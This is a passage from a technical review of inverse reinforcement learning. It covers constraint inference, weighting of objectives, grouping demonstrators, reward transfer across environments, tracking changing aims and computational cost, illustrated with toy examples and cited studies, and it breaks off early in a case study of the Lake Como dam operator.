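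Their own method does not need to know the demonstrators' rewards. It describes each demonstrator's policy by its expected feature totals, and treats a policy as safe if its totals match a mixture of the demonstrated ones. This works because if two policies keep their expected costs within the limits, so does any mixture of them. For a new task, the method looks for the best policy within this safe set. If all the demonstrations are safe and their totals are known exactly, the chosen policy is guaranteed to be safe, and no larger set has this guarantee without further assumptions.

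Lindner and colleagues tested the method in 10 by 10 grids with limits on how often the agent could visit certain cells. It always found safe policies, while none of the IRL methods did, even one that was given the demonstrators' true rewards. In a driving simulator, the IRL policies usually avoided crashes, since crashes also lowered the reward, but they broke speed limits and drove too close to other cars. They broke the rules much more often when the researchers combined the penalty learned by IRL with a new reward, probably because the penalty was no longer the right size.

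Staying safe limits performance when demonstrations are scarce. The driving method needed about 200 demonstrations to achieve high returns. When the safe set was small, the planner sometimes found no acceptable policy, and the car stopped before the intersection. With one demonstration, the safe set contains only policies with the same feature totals as that demonstration, so the method can do little more than copy it.

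Methods that assume a known reward can need less data, but they can overfit. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) presents a method that selects the constraints that make the demonstrations most probable. Suppose two routes are equally good and a demonstrator picks between them at random. There is a one in four chance that three recordings all show the same route. If they do, forbidding the other route raises the probability of the recordings from 1/8 to 1, so an algorithm with no penalty on additional constraints will add this false constraint.

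These methods can also miss real constraints. If the best policy under the known reward already avoids a forbidden area, they will never mark the area as forbidden, but the best policy for a later task may enter it. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) therefore attaches a measure of confidence to the constraints it infers. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) instead learns constraints from people's comparisons of behaviour, which can include behaviour that a careful demonstrator would never show.

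## Estimating trade-offs between objectives from few demonstrations

Some demonstrators balance their objectives in ways that no weighted sum captures, but suppose the camp's driver does use one. The analyst knows the objectives (water and food) but not their weights. With the bigger truck, the driver can bring 10 crates of water (A), 6 crates of each (B), or 10 crates of food (C), and chooses B.

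If water has weight w and food has weight 1 − w, A is worth 10w, B is worth 6 and C is worth 10(1 − w). B is the best load only if w lies between 0.4 and 0.6. One choice of B therefore rules out four-fifths of the possible weights, but it doesn't favour any of the rest. If the driver is perfectly optimal, recording the same choice every day for a year wouldn't narrow the range. Under the noisy models, days when the driver picks A or C by mistake can provide more information about the weights, but a consistent driver rarely makes such mistakes. With equal weights and β = 10, one happens about once in 11,000 days.

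Giving the driver a different set of options narrows the range at once. Suppose the driver has to choose between B and a load of 9 crates of water and 3 of food, which is worth 3 + 6w. The new load is better if w is above 0.5, so either choice halves the range. An analyst who only wants to copy the driver's choices among the original options doesn't need this information, because B is the best of those options for every weight from 0.4 to 0.6.

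### One demonstrator and several known objectives

Hwang, Weihs and colleagues (2023), in *Promptable Behaviors*, estimated weights for five objectives. Their simulated robot searches a house for an object while trying to save time, take a short path, explore the house, see many objects and stay safe. The method works like this:

1. Train one policy that takes the weights as an input, using new random weights in each episode.
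2. Record a person's demonstration.
3. Adjust the weights by gradient descent to make the recorded actions as probable as possible under that policy.
4. Repeat step 3 from several starting points and average the results.

Step 3 fits at most five numbers and needs no inner loop, because the policy already covers every set of weights. That computation happens in step 1, which took 130 million training steps.

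The researchers also estimated weights from written instructions and from comparisons. A person chooses between two routes in a pairwise comparison, and between two pairs of routes in the group comparisons below, where each pair is made with its own set of weights. Cosine similarity measures how closely the estimated weights match those chosen by human experts, and a value of 1 means the proportions are identical. For the win rate, people saw two routes made for different scenarios and picked the one that better suited a given scenario, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

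| Source of the weights | Similarity to experts' weights | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 demonstration | 0.71 | 55.6% |
| 50 pairwise comparisons | 0.36 | 55.2% |
| 500 pairwise comparisons | 0.90 | not reported |
| 5 group comparisons | 0.69 | not reported |
| 10 group comparisons | 0.79 | not reported |
| 25 group comparisons | 0.94 | 65.0% |
| 1 written instruction, interpreted by ChatGPT | 0.61 | 60.0% |

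The result for one demonstration is weaker than it looks. Each scenario prioritized one or two objectives. Equal weights, which require no data, would score 0.45 against an expert who puts all the weight on one objective and 0.63 against one who splits it evenly between two. Hwang and colleagues suggest that the weights estimated from demonstrations were so evenly spread because several sets of weights can produce the same route. Several sets of weights could also explain the driver's choice of B.

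### Pooling people who want different things

Now suppose the recordings come from many drivers. Half give water a weight of 0.8 and choose A, and the other half give it 0.2 and choose C. An analyst who treats them all as one driver, with positive weights that add up to 1, will estimate a weight of 0.5 for water and recommend B, which nobody chose.

B is worth 6 to every driver, while the load each driver chose is worth 8 to that driver. If everyone has to bring the same load, B is still a reasonable compromise, because A and C are each worth 8 to half the drivers and 2 to the other half, an average of 5. But choosing B doesn't imitate any individual driver well, and a weight of 0.5 doesn't describe any driver's preferences.

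The analyst can detect the problem in this case. With β = 1, the pooled model predicts that drivers will choose B 58 per cent of the time, so the chance of seeing no B in ten recordings would be about 1 in 5,000. If the weights are unconstrained, the algorithm drives both towards minus infinity, because no positive weights make A and C both better than B.

### Fitting a reward to each group

Multi-intention IRL sorts the demonstrations into groups and learns a reward for each. Many versions use expectation-maximisation, which alternates between guessing who belongs to which group and refitting the rewards. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, apply it to known objectives with unknown weights:

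1. Choose the number of groups, K, and give each group starting weights.
2. For each demonstration, calculate the probability that it came from each group.
3. Set each group's share of the population to the average of these probabilities.
4. Refit each group's weights by maximum entropy IRL, counting each demonstration in proportion to its probability of belonging to that group.
5. Look for states that no demonstrator visited, and mark one as forbidden to everybody if doing so makes the demonstrations sufficiently more probable.
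6. Repeat from step 2 until the estimates settle.

With trial weights of 0.8 and 0.2, equal shares and β = 1, a driver who brings A has a 99.8 per cent probability of belonging to the first group, while a driver who brings B is equally likely to belong to either.

The procedure can settle on a poor grouping if the starting weights are bad. In *LiMIIRL*, Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021) therefore first cluster the demonstrations by their features and start from those clusters. They prove that this starting point is close to the best solution if the groups behave differently enough.

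Shah and colleagues tested their method on a small grid with 20 unlabelled trajectories. Ten came from a simulated agent that preferred grass and ten from one that preferred rocks. The method found each agent's preferred terrain and the forbidden water cells, but it also marked some harmless cells as forbidden because neither agent had visited them.

Shah and colleagues then compared one group with two over 50 repetitions. Adding the second group raised the average log-probability of a trajectory from −203.73 to −203.70. They report that this gain is statistically significant across the repetitions, but it comes to only about 0.7 for a set of 20 trajectories. Akaike's criterion, a common rule for choosing between models, requires a gain of at least 1 for each added parameter, or 5 here, because the second group adds four terrain weights and a share. An analyst using this criterion on one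 such data set would therefore have chosen a single group, although there were two. The error in the forbidden cells was also nearly the same with one group as with two. The comparison did not measure the error in the weights, where pooling should do the most harm.

Splitting 30 demonstrations into three equal groups leaves about 10 for each reward, which makes random errors about 1.7 times as large as they would be with all 30. A group that makes up a tenth of the population will supply three of the 30 demonstrations on average, and there is a 4 per cent chance that it will supply none.

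If the groups differ only slightly, pooling their demonstrations can be more accurate than fitting each group separately, even when the analyst knows which group each demonstration came from. Suppose a single demonstration gives a weight with a standard error of 0.3, and each of two groups provides ten demonstrations. Fitting the groups separately gives each weight a standard error of 0.095. Pooling them lowers the standard error to 0.067 but biases each group's estimate by half the difference between the two weights. Pooling therefore has the smaller typical error if the weights differ by less than about 0.13.

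*Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses a compromise between pooling demonstrations and splitting them into groups. All groups share a network that turns states into features, and each group has its own smaller network that turns those features into a reward. The shared network can learn from every demonstration.

### Groups with the same aim and different habits

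*A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2026) groups demonstrations by behaviour before learning any reward, whereas the methods above group them by the reward that best explains them. A neural network maps each trajectory to a vector, placing similar trajectories close together. The method then links each trajectory to its nearest neighbours, treats tightly linked sets as groups without requiring the analyst to choose K, and fits a reward to each group.

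The experiments used 100 demonstrations of each type of behaviour in five simulated robot tasks. In a hopping task with three types, an older method that needs the number of groups, K, set in advance grouped the demonstrations perfectly with K = 3. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, its score fell to 0.36 with K = 6 and 0.13 with K = 12. The new method scored 1 and does not need K.

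In a task where a robot arm reaches for one of six targets, however, the new method found 12 groups. It separated demonstrations that reached the same target with the elbow bent in different directions. This distinction is useful to someone who wants to choose the elbow position, but the true reward depended only on the distance to the target. The EPIC distance between the separate rewards and the true reward was 0.71, compared with 0.62 for the older method with K = 6. When Mone and colleagues combined the groups' rewards by taking the highest value at each step, the EPIC distance fell to 0.54.

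People who act differently may therefore want the same thing, and splitting them up leaves fewer demonstrations from which to learn their shared aim.

### Choosing the number of groups

More groups always allow a closer fit to the training demonstrations, so the analyst should choose K on held-out ones:

1. Divide the demonstrators into five sets, keeping all of each person's recordings together.
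2. For each K from 1 upwards, fit the groups to four of the sets, using several random starts.
3. For each held-out person, calculate the probability of their recordings under each group's reward, then average these probabilities using the groups' shares as weights. Take the logarithm.
4. Repeat until every set has been held out once, and average the scores.
5. Choose the smallest K whose score is within one standard error of the best, and refit on everyone.

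Scoring each held-out person only under the best-fitting group would be a mistake, because each added group gives everyone another chance of a good match.

For the drivers who choose A or C, the average log-probability of a held-out choice is −1.55 with one group weighted 0.5, and −0.82 with two groups weighted 0.8 and 0.2. Ten held-out drivers are enough to make this difference obvious. In Shah and colleagues' grid, the gain was about 0.03 per trajectory, measured on the trajectories used for fitting, so a few held-out trajectories would not have been enough to detect it.

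The analyst also needs to know which recordings belong to the same person. If each recording is anonymous and covers one day, an even split between A and C could mean that half the drivers prefer A and half prefer C, or that every driver chooses at random each day. Two or three days of recordings from each driver would usually be enough to distinguish these cases.

Some methods infer K from the data. *Inverse Reinforce Learning with Nonparametric Behavior Clustering* (2017) describes an algorithm that can create a new group whenever the existing ones don't fit. *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* builds on the Chinese restaurant process, in which each new demonstration joins a group with a probability proportional to its size, or starts a new one. The analyst still has to set how readily new groups form. In the standard version, a setting of 1 implies an average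 of four groups among 30 demonstrations before the algorithm processes them, and a setting of 3 implies almost eight. With so few demonstrations, this setting can largely determine the inferred K.

### Demonstrators who differ in skill

Someone who brings A might value water more than the expert does, or might have the same aims but be worse at the job. In the second case, the analyst should keep one reward and use a known limit on the performance gap to narrow down what that reward could be, as Poiani and colleagues propose.

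Suppose the expert brings B and an amateur brings A, and the analyst knows that the amateur's load is at most 0.5 worse by the expert's standard. Then 6 − 10w is at most 0.5, so w is at least 0.55. This narrows the range of w from 0.4–0.6 to 0.55–0.6. A limit of 2 would add nothing, because the expert's choice already implies it.

The amateur's choices also have to differ from the expert's often enough to be informative. If the amateur brings A on only one day in twenty and B otherwise, an average loss of at most 0.5 allows A to be up to 10 worse than B, which again adds no information. Poiani and colleagues show that rare actions by the less skilled demonstrators also raise the number of observations needed in the worst case.

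The result depends on the stated limit being true. If the driver's real weight is 0.5, A is 1 worse than B, so a stated limit of 0.5 wrongly rules out the real weight. The analyst may not notice unless another demonstrator's choice contradicts the result. For instance, an amateur with the same stated limit might bring C, which would require a weight of at most 0.45.

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, do not require an optimal expert. They keep every reward under which each demonstrator is within a stated distance of optimal, then choose the one that best separates the demonstrators from a poor baseline policy. In one test, 20 portals offered shortcuts across a grid, and each demonstrator knew about only one of them. The researchers measured how far the truly optimal policy fell short of the best policy under the learned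 reward. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, this shortfall fell from 0.39 to 0.04. With maximum entropy IRL on the pooled data, it fell only from 0.56 to 0.55. Nineteen of the 20 demonstrators ignored any given portal, so the pooled data made ignoring it appear optimal.

Each demonstrator supplied 100 trajectories, so this did not test performance with little data. Kim and colleagues suggest that analysts who don't know the limits start with loose ones and tighten them gradually while watching performance on validation data.

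### Asking people to compare options

Comparisons let the analyst choose the trade-off that a person has to judge. Cherukuri and Lala (2025), in *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences*, study how many are needed. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy is better on one objective without being worse on another. Despite the title, the method takes the reward for each objective as known and learns only the weights. It assumes that a person prefers policy 1 to policy 2 with probability

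1 / (1 + exp(−η w·(V₁ − V₂)))

where V₁ and V₂ list the policies' returns on each objective, w holds the weights, and η sets how consistent the person is. Estimating w is then an ordinary logistic regression. The method goes on to sample plausible weights, find the best policy for each, and discard any policy that another one beats on all counts.

The main theorem says that for d objectives, a number of comparisons of order

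d log(1/δ) / ε²

is enough to estimate the weights to within ε with probability 1 − δ. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many comparisons. The proof as written supports only a weaker result. It needs the error in the regression's loss to be of order ε², which by its own formula takes a number of comparisons of order 1/ε⁴, or 100 times as many when ε is 0.1. The rate in the theorem is the usual one for logistic regression, so it is probably right, but it needs a different proof.

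The theorem also requires comparisons that vary in every direction. If people are only asked to trade water against food, their answers give no information about the weight on fuel. Cherukuri and Lala acknowledge that people often compare similar trajectories in practice, which can leave the weights undetermined.

The experiments used only simulated preferences. In a thermostat with three temperatures, the true weights on energy and comfort were 0.3 and 0.7, and the average estimates were 0.23 and 0.77. The total error in the weights was almost the same as with plain logistic regression (0.136 against 0.139), but the full method adds a choice of policies with different trade-offs. Its estimated weights had a cosine similarity of 0.99 to the true ones, only slightly higher than the 0.94 for randomly drawn weights.

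Demonstrations and comparisons work best together, with the demonstrations collected first. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) uses demonstrations to estimate the reward roughly and comparisons to refine the estimate. In simulations, this took far fewer questions than comparisons alone. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) proves that asking the questions after collecting the demonstrations is more efficient, and warns that too many imprecise demonstrations may make the estimate worse.

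The driver example shows why the order matters. Suppose the true weight is 0.57 and the analyst can ask two questions, each of which halves the remaining range. If the analyst asks them after the choice of B, they narrow the range from 0.4–0.6 to 0.55–0.6. If the analyst asks them first, they narrow it from 0–1 to 0.5–0.75, and the choice of B then narrows it to 0.5–0.6, which is twice as wide as the range from the other order.

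Whether a comparison takes less time than another demonstration depends on what the person has to do to answer it. The driver can choose between two loads in seconds, while another day's recording takes a day and will probably show B again. In Hwang and colleagues' experiment, each group comparison involved looking at four routes, so 25 comparisons involved looking at 100 routes. They tested only one demonstration per estimate, so their results don't show how ten demonstrations would have compared with ten questions.

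Comparisons can also save the work of sorting people into groups based on their behaviour. Asking each driver to choose between A and C would identify those with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 almost perfectly. But the questions cover only the objectives the analyst has thought of. Asking a driver to compare crates of water and food will not reveal that the driver tends to avoid a dangerous road, but a recording of the trip might.

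## Updating the reward when the environment or the aims change

Even accurate weights can go out of date. Suppose the cyclist, who used to ride through the park on 88 per cent of mornings, starts taking the road on most of them. If the park path has flooded, the environment has changed but the cyclist dislikes traffic as much as ever, so the analyst should keep the old reward and plan again with new transition probabilities. If the cyclist has got used to traffic, the aims have changed, and the old recordings describe preferences the cyclist no longer has.

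### When only the environment changes

The old recordings may not have determined the reward well enough for the new environment. Suppose the park path is muddy on one morning in ten and the cyclist doesn't mind mud, so the true reward adds nothing for either a dry or a muddy path. A reward of +10 for a dry path and −90 for a muddy one averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 90 = 0, so it predicts the same rides. If a wet winter makes the path muddy on two mornings in ten, the average falls to −10. The park is then worth −1 under this reward, so a planner takes the road, while the cyclist keeps riding through the mud.

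The same thing can happen if the analyst had the wrong figure for mud from the start. Skalse and Abate prove that, as with a wrong discount factor, unlimited demonstrations cannot guarantee a STARC distance below 0.5 from the true reward if the assumed transition probabilities are wrong by any amount, for even one action in one state. The theorem covers all three standard behavioural models, and any other in which only an action's expected reward matters, not how that reward divides between the possible outcomes. A smaller error doesn't help, because rewards of +100 and −900 produce the same drop of 10 if mud becomes just one percentage point more common.

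Skalse and Abate also give an example with a slippery grid, where an agent that tries to go right is equally likely to move straight right, diagonally up-right, or diagonally down-right. One reward gives 1 for any move to the right and −1 for any move to the left. Another gives −1 for a straight move right and 2 for a diagonal one, with the signs reversed for moves to the left. On the slippery grid, both rewards average 1 when the agent tries to go right, so demonstrations there can't distinguish between them. On a dry grid, where every move is straight, an agent goes right under the first reward and left under the second.

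Many algorithms would avoid these worst cases. An algorithm that penalises large rewards, for example, would choose zero over +10 and −90. A reward that depends only on the state and the action is the same whatever the action leads to. But shaping can still make such a reward depend on the old probability of mud, because the bonus it adds to an action depends on where that action used to lead.

### Recordings from several environments

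A second environment can remove this ambiguity. In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) work out when it does for demonstrators who share a reward and follow entropy-regularised policies. If the analyst knows one demonstrator's action probabilities, the reward is determined except for one unknown per state, the state's value. With two demonstrators in different environments, both sets of values must give the same reward, which produces one linear equation for each state-action pair.

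As with demonstrators who discount differently, the reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the number of independent equations is one less than the number of unknowns. For two environments with S states, that number is 2S − 1. A grid with 100 states and 4 actions gives 400 equations for 200 unknown values, so 199 of the equations must be independent. The number of independent equations depends only on the transition probabilities and discount factors, so the analyst can run the test before recording any demonstrations. In Rolland and colleagues' 100-state grid, two environments passed when moves failed at different rates (settings of 0.2 and 0.4), even with the same discount factor.

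Even when the test shows that a reward is identifiable, a few demonstrations may not be enough to estimate it accurately. Suppose a machine moves between two rooms using two buttons, "stay" and "switch". In one building the buttons always work, and in another they do the opposite 10 per cent of the time. Three of the four equations are independent, so the reward is identifiable. It is still identifiable if the buttons do the opposite only 1 per cent of the time, but with γ = 0.9, a given error in the estimated action probabilities then distorts the reward about ten times as much. Rolland and colleagues provide a stricter test for when the transition probabilities must also be estimated, but it doesn't allow for errors in the action probabilities.

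Some rewards fail the test no matter how many demonstrators the analyst records. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward is never fully identifiable if the state includes a variable that evolves on its own, such as the weather. The cyclist may love sunshine, but no choice of route affects the weather, so the choices can't reveal this preference. A planner doesn't need to know about it, because it makes no difference to the best route.

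They therefore add a milder test of whether every reward that fits two demonstrators would produce an optimal policy in a particular third environment. A demonstrator in the third environment would add S unknown values. If the new equations add only S independent ones, all of them are needed to determine those values, so the third demonstrator would reveal nothing new about the reward and the old reward is safe to use there. If they add more than S, some reward that fits the first two demonstrators gives a suboptimal policy there.

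In a 400-state grid with random wind, four demonstrators who faced different wind patterns were enough for the reward to carry over to other wind patterns. In a model of company investment, also with 400 states, two environments gave 552 of the 799 independent equations needed for full identification. The reward still carried over to a third environment with much larger random shocks to productivity. When the researchers restricted the reward to a weighted sum of three known features, two environments identified the weights exactly.

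Rolland and colleagues point out that one demonstrator who adapts to a changing environment can take the place of several. A flood in the park can therefore help the analyst, who should keep the old recordings, pair them with the old transition probabilities, and fit one reward to the recordings from before and after the flood. This works only if the cyclist's aims stayed the same and the cyclist has had time to adapt.

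The mathematics assumes exact action probabilities, so experiments are a better guide to performance with little data. The review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites successes in using inferred rewards to guide self-driving vehicles in unfamiliar environments. In *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022) learned a state-only reward from a single recording of a simulated four-legged robot. A policy trained on that reward for a disabled version of the robot scored 188, compared with 320 for a policy trained on the true reward. The best of the three older methods they tested scored 156, and the worst −1.

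Repeating IRL in the disabled robot's environment with the old recording raised the score to 222. If the analyst can refit the reward, doing so may therefore work better than reusing the old one, even without new demonstrations.

### When the aims change

If the aims have changed, adding new recordings to the old ones gives a reward that describes neither period. Suppose the cyclist's traffic weight was −3 for 100 mornings and 0 for the next 100. The cyclist took the road on about 12 per cent of the earlier mornings and 73 per cent of the later ones. A single fit to all 200 mornings gives a weight of about −1.3, which predicts the road on 43 per cent of mornings.

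An analyst can test whether the aims have changed by fitting one reward to both periods, using each period's transition probabilities, and comparing how well it predicts held-out recordings with how well rewards fitted separately to each period do. If the single reward predicts about as well, the change in behaviour gives no reason to think the aims have changed. If it predicts much worse, something other than the environment has probably changed, but that could be the demonstrator's skill rather than the aims.

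The analyst also needs to limit how often the reward can change, because a separate reward for each action could explain any recording. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that rewards which vary over time are even more ambiguous than fixed ones, and offers an efficient algorithm that finds the explanation with the fewest changes. Assuming few changes is sensible for someone who changes jobs, but it would represent someone's slowly growing confidence in traffic as a few sudden shifts.

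### How many old demonstrations to keep

The simplest way to follow changing aims is to fit the reward only to the latest demonstrations. If there are too few of them, the reward overfits, but going further back brings in demonstrations of earlier aims, so the reward lags behind the current ones.

In this invented example, the aims shift after every 200 demonstrations, and the reward's single weight rises by 1 at each shift. A reliable fit, meaning one with a standard error of 0.1, needs 500 demonstrations. The estimate is roughly the average of the true weights in the window, plus chance error. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) size of each error over time.

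| Demonstrations in the window | Chance error | Error from lag | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| 55 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| 100 | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| 200 | 0.16 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| 500 | 0.10 | 1.28 | 1.29 |

The 500-demonstration window would be reliable if the aims were fixed, but it is the worst in the table because at most 200 of its demonstrations reflect the current aims. The best window holds about 55 demonstrations, and its error is still more than four times the target. Even an analyst who knew exactly when each shift happened, and discarded everything before it, would have only 200 usable demonstrations by the next shift, giving an error of 0.16 at best.

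Therefore, no choice of window can solve the problem. The analyst has to collect demonstrations faster or reduce the number each fit needs, for instance by using fewer features or a prior centred on the previous reward. Such a prior also makes the estimated reward lag if the aims change by more than the prior allows for.

The analyst can also update the estimate a little after every observation instead of using a window. If the updates get smaller over time, the estimate settles and eventually stops responding to change. With a constant step size α, the influence of each old observation is multiplied by 1 − α at every update. In the example, the best constant step size is about 0.03, which gives a typical error of 0.40. This is slightly better than the best window but requires roughly the same compromise between chance error and lag.

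Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, studies how to track a reward that changes over time. The motivating example is inferring the objective of an adversary's radar while the radar is still adapting. The method uses noisy gradients, which show the direction in which a small change would improve the radar's performance. Ordinary demonstrations contain only states and actions, so the method doesn't apply to them directly.

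### Aims that come back

Discarding old demonstrations loses useful data if the demonstrator returns to earlier aims. If the aims in the invented example alternated between two rewards, the analyst could pool the periods that share a reward. The analyst would then have 500 demonstrations of the first reward after 900 in total, and 500 of the second after 1,100. After that, the analyst would only have to identify the active reward, which takes far less data than learning a new one.

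*Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) presents PRISM, a method for learning several rewards from demonstrations without knowing when the demonstrator switches between them. PRISM works like expectation-maximisation methods that sort demonstrations into groups, but it assigns each recorded step, rather than each whole demonstration, to one of K rewards. It calculates the probability that a reward was active at a step by combining how well that reward explains the action with the output of a small neural network that has processed the recording so far.

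The network's memory matters when switches depend on earlier events. HIQL, an older method, treats each switch as depending only on the current aim, so it cannot represent an animal that gives up after several failures. SWIRL, another older method, adds recent history to the state, but the number of states then grows quickly with the length of that history. In a maze with 127 positions, a history of two positions requires 127² = 16,129 states.

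Sheng and colleagues tested PRISM on 238 recordings of thirsty mice in that maze, each 500 steps long. With K = 3, it found separate rewards for seeking water, returning home and exploring. Its average log-probability on held-out actions was −0.65, compared with −0.73 for SWIRL. This means PRISM typically gave the mice's actions a probability of 52 per cent, compared with SWIRL's 48 per cent. The fit took about five minutes on a laptop's graphics processor.

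Nobody knows the mice's true rewards, so Sheng and colleagues also tested PRISM on a small grid where a simulated agent becomes more likely to abandon its goal each time it hits a barrier. PRISM predicted the agent's actions best. In their figures, it also had the lowest error on the "abandon" reward, 5.60 against 6.74 for a method that fits a single reward. The single-reward method had the smaller error on the "goal" reward, 2.06 against 2.40, although Sheng and colleagues report that PRISM recovered both rewards most accurately.

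Choosing K is also difficult. In recordings of people operating a robot arm, the held-out score kept improving up to K = 6, the highest value tested, but from K = 5 onward the extra rewards described brief adjustments of the gripper. Choosing K by this score alone would therefore have split the recordings too finely to interpret. PRISM also needs complete recordings before it starts, so it can explain past switches but can't follow aims as they change.

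### What an update costs

Updating a reward requires collecting new demonstrations, refitting the reward, and testing it again. The fitting time is the number of reward revisions multiplied by the time each inner loop takes to solve for a policy. In another invented example, a warehouse robot's reward needs 100 revisions and each inner loop takes 3 hours, so fitting takes 300 hours, or 12.5 days. Training five new policies on the finished reward, as in the retraining test, adds 15 hours.

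If the warehouse records 20 demonstrations a day and its aims change every 200 demonstrations, the aims change every ten days, so the new reward is out of date before the fit has finished. More computers would speed up the retraining test, because the five policies can train at the same time. The revisions must run one after another, since each depends on the policy from the one before, but more computers may shorten each inner loop.

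### Taking one policy step at a time

Much of the work in the inner loop is wasted, because the algorithm finds the best policy for a reward that it is about to change. Zeng and colleagues replace the two nested loops with a single one:

1. Improve the current policy by one step under the current reward.
2. Take one recorded trajectory from the expert and generate one with the new policy.
3. Change the reward's parameters slightly, to raise the score of the expert's trajectory relative to the policy's.
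4. Repeat.

The policy is never quite optimal for the current reward, which could distort step 3. The method still works because the policy approaches the optimum quickly for any fixed reward, and the small steps change the reward slowly enough for the policy to stay close to optimal. Zeng and colleagues prove that the average squared gradient of the fit shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, where K is now the number of iterations. The algorithm approaches the best possible fit if the reward is a weighted sum of features, but with a neural network reward it may settle where the gradient is near zero even though a better fit exists.

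With one expert trajectory for each of five simulated robots, the policies scored 80 to 98 per cent as much as the expert when the reward could depend on both state and action. Behaviour cloning scored less than 15 per cent on every robot. These scores show that the shortcut can still produce a good policy, but the theorem is stated in iterations, so the time saved depends on how many are needed and how long each one takes. In the warehouse, if each iteration took two minutes, the single loop would take 67 hours instead of 300 with 2,000 iterations, but 333 hours with 10,000.

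### Starting from the expert's states

The inner loop can also be slow because the learner may have to search a huge number of action sequences. With two possible actions at each of 50 steps, there are about 10¹⁵. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues prove in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (2023) that on the hardest problems, standard IRL needs a number of trials that grows exponentially with the length of the task.

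Demonstrations show which states a good policy visits, so Swamy and colleagues start the learner in those states. In one version, the algorithm picks a random moment in a demonstration, puts the learner in the state the expert was in, tries a random action, and lets the current policy finish the run. The number of trials per revision grows with the cube of the task's length and the square of the number of actions. For 50 steps and two actions, that factor is 500,000, excluding the terms for accuracy and confidence.

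However, a learner that practises only from the expert's states may not learn to recover from its own mistakes. Swamy and colleagues prove that its loss can grow with the square of the task's length, as in the classic argument against behaviour cloning. Their practical algorithm, FILTER, therefore mixes the expert's states with ordinary starting states. It found good policies significantly faster than standard IRL in four of the five environments tested. An equal mix worked better for walking robots, while using only the expert's states worked better in mazes, where exploration is hardest.

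The experiments used 25 demonstrations each to avoid problems from scarce data, so they don't show how well the method works with five. The method also needs a simulator that can start from any chosen state, which a physical robot usually can't do. If the environment has changed, the recorded states may be poor places to start; after a flood, for example, many of the cyclist's recorded states would be under water.

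*Accelerating Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Expert Bootstrapping* (2024) avoids the need for such a simulator by adding the expert's recorded steps to the experience from which the learner updates its policy. In tests by Wu and colleagues on four simulated robots, the learner reached 90 per cent of the expert's performance after 0.7 to 1.5 million steps of practice, much sooner than the same algorithm without the expert's data. Pessimism about unfamiliar actions further reduced the practice needed in most of their tests.

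### Solving for the reward directly

For small environments with known transition probabilities, the analyst may not need an inner loop. If the expert's policy is known, the value of every state under that policy is a linear function of the reward, so the requirement that no other action be better is a set of linear inequalities. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, solve these inequalities with Ng and Russell's linear-programming IRL, including its usual penalty on large rewards, which favours a reward that is zero in most states. Because the problem is convex, a standard solver can find a global optimum.

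On a grid of 256 cells with a known optimal policy, the solver took 1.65 seconds. The policy from the learned reward agreed with the expert's in 94 per cent of cells. Zhu and colleagues say that other IRL algorithms generally need minutes for a problem of this size.

In another test, of changing aims, a simulated snake chased a reward around a grid of 2,304 cells, and the reward moved to a random cell each time the snake reached it. The recording contained 2,022 actions and 48 reward locations, or about 42 actions per location. Fitting the actions for each location separately took about 9 milliseconds per location, or 432 milliseconds in total, and recovered every location exactly.

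This success is weak evidence that the method can track real changes of aim, because the researchers told the algorithm when the reward moved. Each segment ends when the snake reaches its target, so reading off the last cell of each segment would have found the same 48 locations. With real demonstrators, the analyst would have to estimate the boundaries first, and a misplaced boundary would mix two aims in one fit. Zhu and colleagues suggest methods that detect sudden changes in a series, or models with hidden aims, such as HIQL.

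The assumption that only a few states have a reward also explains how 42 actions could be enough. That assumption suits a snake with one target better than a driver who balances water against food.

Fitting the reward faster doesn't shorten the other two steps. If the warehouse cut its 300 hours of fitting to 3, it would still need 15 hours of computing for the retraining test and ten days to record 200 demonstrations. Asking people directly about the trade-off that seems to have changed may then be the quickest way to update the reward.

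## Results in water management, intensive care, route planning and language models

The dam at Lake Como in northern Italy dates from 1946, and floods and droughts have since given its operator several reasons to change priorities. Applying IRL to the dam's daily records shows how the method handles changing aims outside a simulation.

### Water: a dam operator's priorities over 65 years

Farmers downstream of Lake Como want the operator to store snowmelt between May and July for irrigation later in the summer. But storing water raises the lake, which increases the risk of flooding in the city of Como, at the lowest point of the shore. Although these objectives are well known, nobody has written down how much weight the operator gives to each.

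Researchers estimated these weights from records of the lake's level, inflow and releases from 1946 to 2010. They treated each year as one demonstration, which gave them 65 demonstrations of 365 daily steps. Their method needs neither a simulator nor an inner loop:

1. Use behaviour cloning to fit a rule that predicts each day's release from the lake level, the previous day's inflow, the current demand for water and the last two releases.
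2. Estimate from the records how the total for each objective would change if the rule changed slightly.
3. Find the weights, none of them negative and adding up to 1, for which these changes cancel out as nearly as possible, allowing for sampling noise.

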